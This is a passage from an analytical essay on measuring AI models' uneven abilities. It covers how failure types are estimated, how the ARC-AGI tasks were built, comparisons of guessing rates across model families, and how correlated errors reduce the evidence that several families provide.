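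That range accounts only for chance, and the estimate will be too low if both teams try the same kinds of task. In the next example, there are actually 200 types of failure. Fifty involve pictures, which both teams think of trying, and 150 involve things that rarely occur to either team, such as keeping track of a long conversation.

| | Types that exist | First team finds | Second team finds | Expected in common |
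|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 50 | 30 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Everything else | 150 | 10 | 12 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **200** | **40** | **30** | **11.6** |

The teams would report about the same numbers as before and again conclude that roughly 100 types exist, when the true total is 200. They could estimate each area separately, but outside pictures they would have only about one find in common, so the estimate there would be little better than a guess. If neither team had tried an area, such as recorded speech, its failures would not affect the result.

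Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the teams agree to divide the work, they will overlap less than chance would predict. The counted overlap also falls if the teams describe one failure in different words and the judges count it twice. If the judges recognised only eight of the 12 shared types, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150.

The total is therefore not very trustworthy on its own. Comparing totals between models is safer, because the same two teams will probably have similar blind spots each time. If their estimate fell from 100 for one generation to 20 for the next, the kinds of failures they look for would almost certainly have become rarer.

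### An early attempt with language tasks

In 2020, Facebook researchers working on a project called Adversarial NLI recorded how many attempts people needed to fool a model. They paid people to write statements that would make the model misjudge whether each one followed from a short passage, and had others check the answers. They then trained a stronger model, partly on the examples that had fooled the previous one, and repeated the exercise. Writers needed roughly twice as many attempts to fool the second model as the first. The third was about as hard to fool as the second, although the passages had also become more varied.

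The same laboratory launched Dynabench that year, a website that extended the method to several language tasks. It reported how often people's attempts fooled a model, which is roughly the inverse of the effort needed to find each failure.

These projects showed that researchers can measure how much effort people need to find failures in successive generations of models. But people could search only within tasks that researchers had chosen in advance, so a model that had become hard to fool on those tasks could still have been very weak on others. Training on the examples people found would also have made the next model harder to fool, even if nothing else about it had improved.

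### How people made and tested the ARC tasks

Chollet made the roughly 1,000 tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI himself, according to Scientific American. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Later versions used much larger groups of testers from the general public, in supervised 90-minute sessions.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
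|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 2, for the private tasks | 407 | 486 |
| Candidates tested | Not recorded | 1,848 test grids | 414 games |
| Kept for evaluating AI | 600 puzzles | 360 puzzles | 135 games |
| Minimum human success | None stated | Two people solve at least part | Two people out of ten solve every level |
| Time a person needs | About 30 seconds | 2 to 5 minutes | About 8 minutes |
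| Pay per session | Not recorded | $115 to $150, plus $5 per task solved | $115 to $140, plus $5 per game solved |

The reported human times for ARC-AGI-2 conflict. Chollet and colleagues give a median of 2.2 minutes for each test grid that people solved, while *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average of about five minutes per task. Nearly a third of the tasks had more than one test grid, which may explain part of the difference.

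Based on these figures, paying testers for 515 ARC-AGI-2 sessions would have cost roughly $59,000 to $119,000, depending on fees and bonuses, or about $165 to $330 for each puzzle kept. For ARC-AGI-3, testers would have cost $56,000 to $83,000 if each came once, or about $410 to $610 per game. The cost per item therefore seems to have risen, but each game has at least six levels, so it contains much more than one puzzle. These estimates leave out the designers' salaries, which were probably the largest expense.

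Most of these tasks would not count as easy under a 90% rule. With ten testers, a game that only one person in ten can solve still has a 26% chance of getting the required two successes. Many of the ARC-AGI-3 games, however, had six or more.

The game designers say that thinking of new ideas was often harder than building the games. The strict limits they set themselves probably explain this better than a shortage of easy tasks that AI can't do. Games could not resemble existing video games or each other, or use letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and a player pressing buttons at random could win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Leading models scored below 1% when the games came out in March 2026, so making the games hard for AI can't have been much of an obstacle.

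The third version did not take longer to make, either. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021 and took more than three years. ARC Prize had started on its successor by December 2024 and launched it 15 months later, although by then it had a studio of developers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the move to games as the first major change of format since 2019. With the new format, models immediately failed again, only months after they had outscored the average tester on the puzzles.

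ARC Prize suspects that developers had trained models on large numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps unintentionally. While solving an ARC-AGI puzzle, Gemini 3 used the number code for colours found in ARC-AGI files, though nobody had told it the code. If such training explains most of the progress, failures became harder to find in the old format without becoming rarer in general.

But the new format lasted even less time. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score with a provider adapter. ARC Prize says its tests must keep advancing with AI. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a fourth version about open-ended innovation. If that is right, the next test may be quite different from a puzzle that most people can solve in a few minutes.

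Google DeepMind's prizes for new failures could provide a better measurement. The company would need to publish how many entries it receives, how long people spent on them and how many of the failures recur in repeated trials. Running the same contest again in a year would then show whether finding a failure took more effort.

### Fewer failures, or different ones?

Easy tasks that models fail may become harder to find because the remaining failures take longer to reach, even if models have no fewer weaknesses. From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3, the time a person needs for one task rose about sixteenfold. Small error rates add up over many steps, as in Coey's arithmetic, so a model can fail at long tasks without being bad at any one step.

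A five-minute limit would exclude many such tasks, so easy failures would seem to have almost gone. It would be better to report separately how hard it is to find failures on tasks that take people under a minute, one to five minutes, and five to 20 minutes. If only failures on the shortest tasks became hard to find, models would have become more even on small tasks while still falling behind people on longer ones.

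The remaining failures may also be harder to score. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 several demanding projects in November. It turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console on the first try, without public instructions. When asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and planned a service that would tell equipment sellers which local park and water projects were getting funding. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before the business opened, so nobody knows whether Claude could have run it.

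The weaknesses appeared when Mollick asked Claude to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the finished website, even after checking it with other AI models. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Claude's explanations of the poems' rhythms and word choices were confident but didn't take into account what Auden had written about them. Claude could fix each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had not identified any of them on its own.

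Mollick concludes that the jaggedness is no longer about simple errors, which makes it harder to describe. His trial is good evidence of what an experienced user now runs into during ambitious work, but weaker evidence that simple failures have gone, because he wasn't looking for them. Kelly and colleagues did search for such failures, and in the same month they published pictures of coffee mugs that models still miscounted.

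It is also unclear whether a dull website counts as a failure at an easy task, because few people could build the site but many could probably tell that it was dull. Mollick wonders whether the fault lay in the model, his instructions or a difference in taste. One way to find out would be to ask both the model and 30 people which of two versions of a page is more enjoyable. If at least 27 people choose the same version and the model repeatedly chooses the other, the model has failed at something most people find easy, and no expert has to judge the result.

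A panel would not agree that much on many matters of taste. Searchers might then suspect ten failures and confirm only two, because the panel was divided on the other eight. The cost per confirmed failure would be five times the cost per suspected one, even if users found all ten equally annoying. Researchers should therefore publish the suspected failures they reject and explain why they rejected them. If that list grows while the list of confirmed failures shrinks, part of the rise in cost comes from the difficulty of scoring.

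## Do the same gaps close in every model family?

Searching for failures in one developer's models can't show whether a weakness is common to AI models in general or comes from how that developer trains them. Comparing model families can help. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026, and all had passed the average human tester by early December. But the families have so much in common that five of them may provide little more evidence than one or two independent ones.

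### What a comparison can show

A gap that appears in every model family probably comes from something all the developers share, such as their training text or the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. If only one family has the gap, the likely cause is a choice that its developer could change.

Sometimes one family closes a gap and the others follow within months. This may be general progress, but the followers may have copied the leader, or all the developers may have been working towards the same target, such as a well-known leaderboard. Only general progress gives a reason to expect other gaps to close without special attention. Supporters of the transient view therefore need evidence that several unrelated gaps have closed this way. If counting objects, following a film and planning a party all became easy for every family within a year, it would be hard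 to explain each change by a separate leaderboard.

The strongest sign that uneven abilities will last would be a gap that every model family keeps for several generations. Suppose nothing fundamental prevents four developers from closing a gap, and each has a 50% chance of closing it with each new generation. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all four fail for three generations is 0.5¹², or 1 in 4,096. If they use the same methods and so always succeed or fail together, the chance is 0.5³, or 1 in 8, which is still fairly unlikely. Both figures assume that the developers are trying to close the gap, so a gap that nobody has worked on is weaker evidence.

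### ARC-AGI-3 across three families

At first, all the leading model families did poorly on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The foundation found three systematic patterns of error that explained why both models scored below 1%.

The table adds the latest results, as Faisal reports them.

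| Family | Spring 2026 | Latest score, standard harness | Latest score, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.43% (GPT-5.5) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 100% |
| Gemini | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 49.8% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 97.5% |
| Claude | Below 1% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Not reported |

All three families have now passed OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. Gemini passed it by less than two points with the standard harness, which could be luck, but its score with an adapter leaves little doubt that it can play the games.

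Google probably didn't copy GPT-6 Astra, the first model to come close to a perfect score. Astra's result came out in early September. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an article by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Google was already giving Argon to selected users by September 30. That is too soon for Google to have developed a new model in response. Both companies could still have used the same ideas from earlier research.

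It is harder to rule out that developers were all aiming at the same test. ARC-AGI-3 had a public leaderboard, a large prize and sample games that anyone could study from March onwards. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Specialised systems also did well, with Tufa Labs winning the offline competition at 72.56%.

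The families progressed less evenly on the car-wash question, an unrelated gap. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did about twice as well as GPT-OSS-120B on similar questions. This doesn't show that the whole GPT family was behind, because GPT-OSS-120B is an open model and not OpenAI's best. To compare families fairly, researchers would need to test each developer's leading model on the same date, and few studies of easy tasks do this.

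### A weakness that several families share

Poor visual perception is the best-documented shared weakness. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found it in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and it was still the main source of errors on Kelly and colleagues' test in November 2026.

This gap seems to have lasted through several model generations, but it has been shrinking, at least in Gemini. Comparing families can't show whether the remaining failures come from the architecture or from a lack of suitable pictures in the training data, because all the families may have both problems.

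The inability to learn permanently from new tasks may be a better candidate for a lasting gap, because developers build language models so that their parameters stay fixed during use.

### How often models guess

The families differ most clearly in what they do when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes results for AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall in economically important fields. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly:

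guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

Two models can know the same amount and have very different rates. If each answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% would give about 24 wrong answers to the other 40, while one with a rate of 4% would give fewer than two and decline the rest.

The later figures below come from Artificial Analysis's tests in autumn 2026.

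| Family | Earlier rate | Later rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 92% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 51% (GPT-6 Astra), then 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Claude | 48% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Gemini | 88% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon) and 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus led the test's overall index at launch because it guessed so rarely, while OpenAI's and xAI's models did well mainly because they knew more. A year later, Google's models guessed far less than anyone else's.

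Such large differences suggest a choice by developers rather than a limit of the technology. Every leading model can write "I don't know". Google's guessing rate fell by more than 80 points in under a year, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's fell by 41 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. General ability doesn't explain the differences. Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored the same on Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, but one guessed about 4% of the time and the other 51%.

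Incentives could easily produce these differences. On an ordinary exam, a wrong answer costs no more than a blank one, so it always pays to guess. The AA-Omniscience index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives nothing for declining. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is positive only when p is above 50%. A developer who trains a model with the exam rule will get one that guesses at everything, while a developer who uses the other rule will get one that declines to answer whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right.

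Some ability is still involved, because the model has to estimate p. A developer could also cut the guessing rate crudely, by making the model decline every difficult question, including many it would have got right. The published scores give some idea of this trade-off. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 on the index and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. Together with their guessing rates, these scores imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

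| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but scores higher because it makes far fewer mistakes. It left 37 questions blank and may have been able to answer some of them. Someone looking for ideas to check might prefer Claude's balance, and someone who can't check the answers would probably prefer Gemini's.

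A gap like this is weak evidence about whether jaggedness will last, since developers whose models still have it could probably reduce it if they wanted to. The gap may also come back. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses 8 points more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The pattern Epoch AI called "Claudiness" may be another case of a developer's priorities affecting a model's strengths, though the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

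### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two models can have the same overall score but fail on entirely different questions, so researchers compare individual mistakes to find out whether the models share gaps. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the mistakes that versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions.

| Pair of models | Correlation between errors |
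|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 |

The average correlation was 0.77, and it was 0.78 on the 414 questions left after the researchers removed those whose answers might have leaked into the training data. They compared this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people and concluded that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one.

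The human figures come from earlier research that used different questions, which weakens the comparison with people. Forecasting errors can also be similar without any shared flaw. For example, two forecasters who know nothing and give every event a 50% chance will make identical errors, with a correlation of 1. The models in this study are also old now.

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can also measure how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that this agreement rose with accuracy and was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The link with accuracy could mean that models' remaining mistakes are becoming more alike.

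But, as the researchers acknowledge, agreement could grow with ability simply because some wrong answers are closer to being right. Suppose a question has three wrong options. Weak models that choose among them at random will agree a third of the time. Stronger models may mostly avoid two implausible options, so that when they err, they choose the plausible one 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. They will then agree 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time, even if their training had nothing in common.

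*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) deals with tempting answers by using other models as a baseline. Each model answers the questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, five times. This gives 25 pairings per question for any two models. If one model chooses the same wrong answer four times and the other chooses it three times, 12 of the 25 pairings count as agreement. The researchers compare the total with the agreement they would expect:

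expected agreement = P(both wrong, if at least one is) × P(two wrong answers match)

The chance that two wrong answers match is estimated from all the other models in the study. Suppose one model is wrong 20% of the time and the other 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of questions and at least one is wrong on 28%, so both are wrong on about 7% of the questions that at least one gets wrong. If other models' wrong answers match 60% of the time, the pair should give the same wrong answer on about 4% of those questions. A pair that does so on 12% has more in common than tempting wrong answers can explain.

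This method works well for finding pairs of models that are unusually alike, but less well for finding gaps that every family has. A mistake that all models make raises both the baseline and the agreement between the two models, so much of its effect cancels out. To find shared gaps, researchers need human answers to the same questions. If most people avoid the tempting option and every model chooses it, the models share a gap.

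### Why five families are not five witnesses

Developers train on much of the same public web text, so a fact or skill that people rarely write about will be rare in all their data. They also train on text written by other companies' models, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because it is common on the web. A model can pick up another model's mistakes this way as well as its skills. Most developers use similar architectures, and they choose what to improve partly based on the same benchmarks.

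These links make it more likely that families will keep or close a gap together. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If the results from n families all have the same variance and a correlation of r with each other, they are worth this many independent results:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

If the results from five model families have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, their average is only about as precise as the average of 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 independent results.

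| Number of families | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.6 | Correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of families would provide less evidence than two independent ones. The three models in the forecasting study have an average correlation of 0.77, so they count as about 1.2 independent models.

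This can change a conclusion a great deal. Suppose that seeing one family close a gap doubles the odds that jaggedness is transient. Five independent families would multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which turns even odds into a probability of 97%. With an effective number of 1.5, they multiply the odds by only about 2.8, for a probability of 73%. (This is a rough guide, because the formula is about averages and not about likelihood ratios.)

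Nobody has measured how strongly the dates on which gaps close are correlated across model families. The 0.6 is close to the 0.59 that an earlier study found between the errors of different small models, but closing dates may be more or less correlated than errors on individual questions. The transient view also predicts that families will close gaps at similar times, so the discount should cover only the similarity that would remain if we already knew which view was right, such as similarity caused by two companies buying the same training data.

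Researchers can learn more by following additional gaps than by adding families. If results from different families have a correlation of 0.6, following ten gaps in five families would provide about as much evidence as 15 independent results, provided the gaps are unrelated. Following one gap in 50 families would provide less evidence than two independent results.

### What a different kind of system would add

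A sixth family like the other five would raise the effective number only from 1.47 to 1.50. A system whose results were independent of theirs would raise it to 2.47. A system whose results had a correlation of 0.2 with those of each family would still raise it to 2.0, as long as researchers gave its results enough weight.

Such a system could also help explain a gap. If it failed at the same easy tasks as GPT, Gemini and Claude, the cause would probably not be transformers or web text. If it succeeded, the gap would come from methods that current developers share, and could disappear if they changed those methods.

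In one limited example from the ARC competition, a 76-million-parameter model that did not start from a large language model seemed to outdo GPT-5.1 on ARC-AGI-2. This suggests that the puzzles were hard for GPT-5.1 because of how OpenAI had trained it, not because they are hard for computers in general. But the smaller model's makers built it for these puzzles, so the same approach may not close gaps elsewhere.

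A system as general as Claude that learned in a different way would be much more informative. If such a system could keep learning permanently while people used it, but still miscounted the coffee mugs without steam, we could attribute the memory gap to how developers build today's models. The counting gap would need another explanation.
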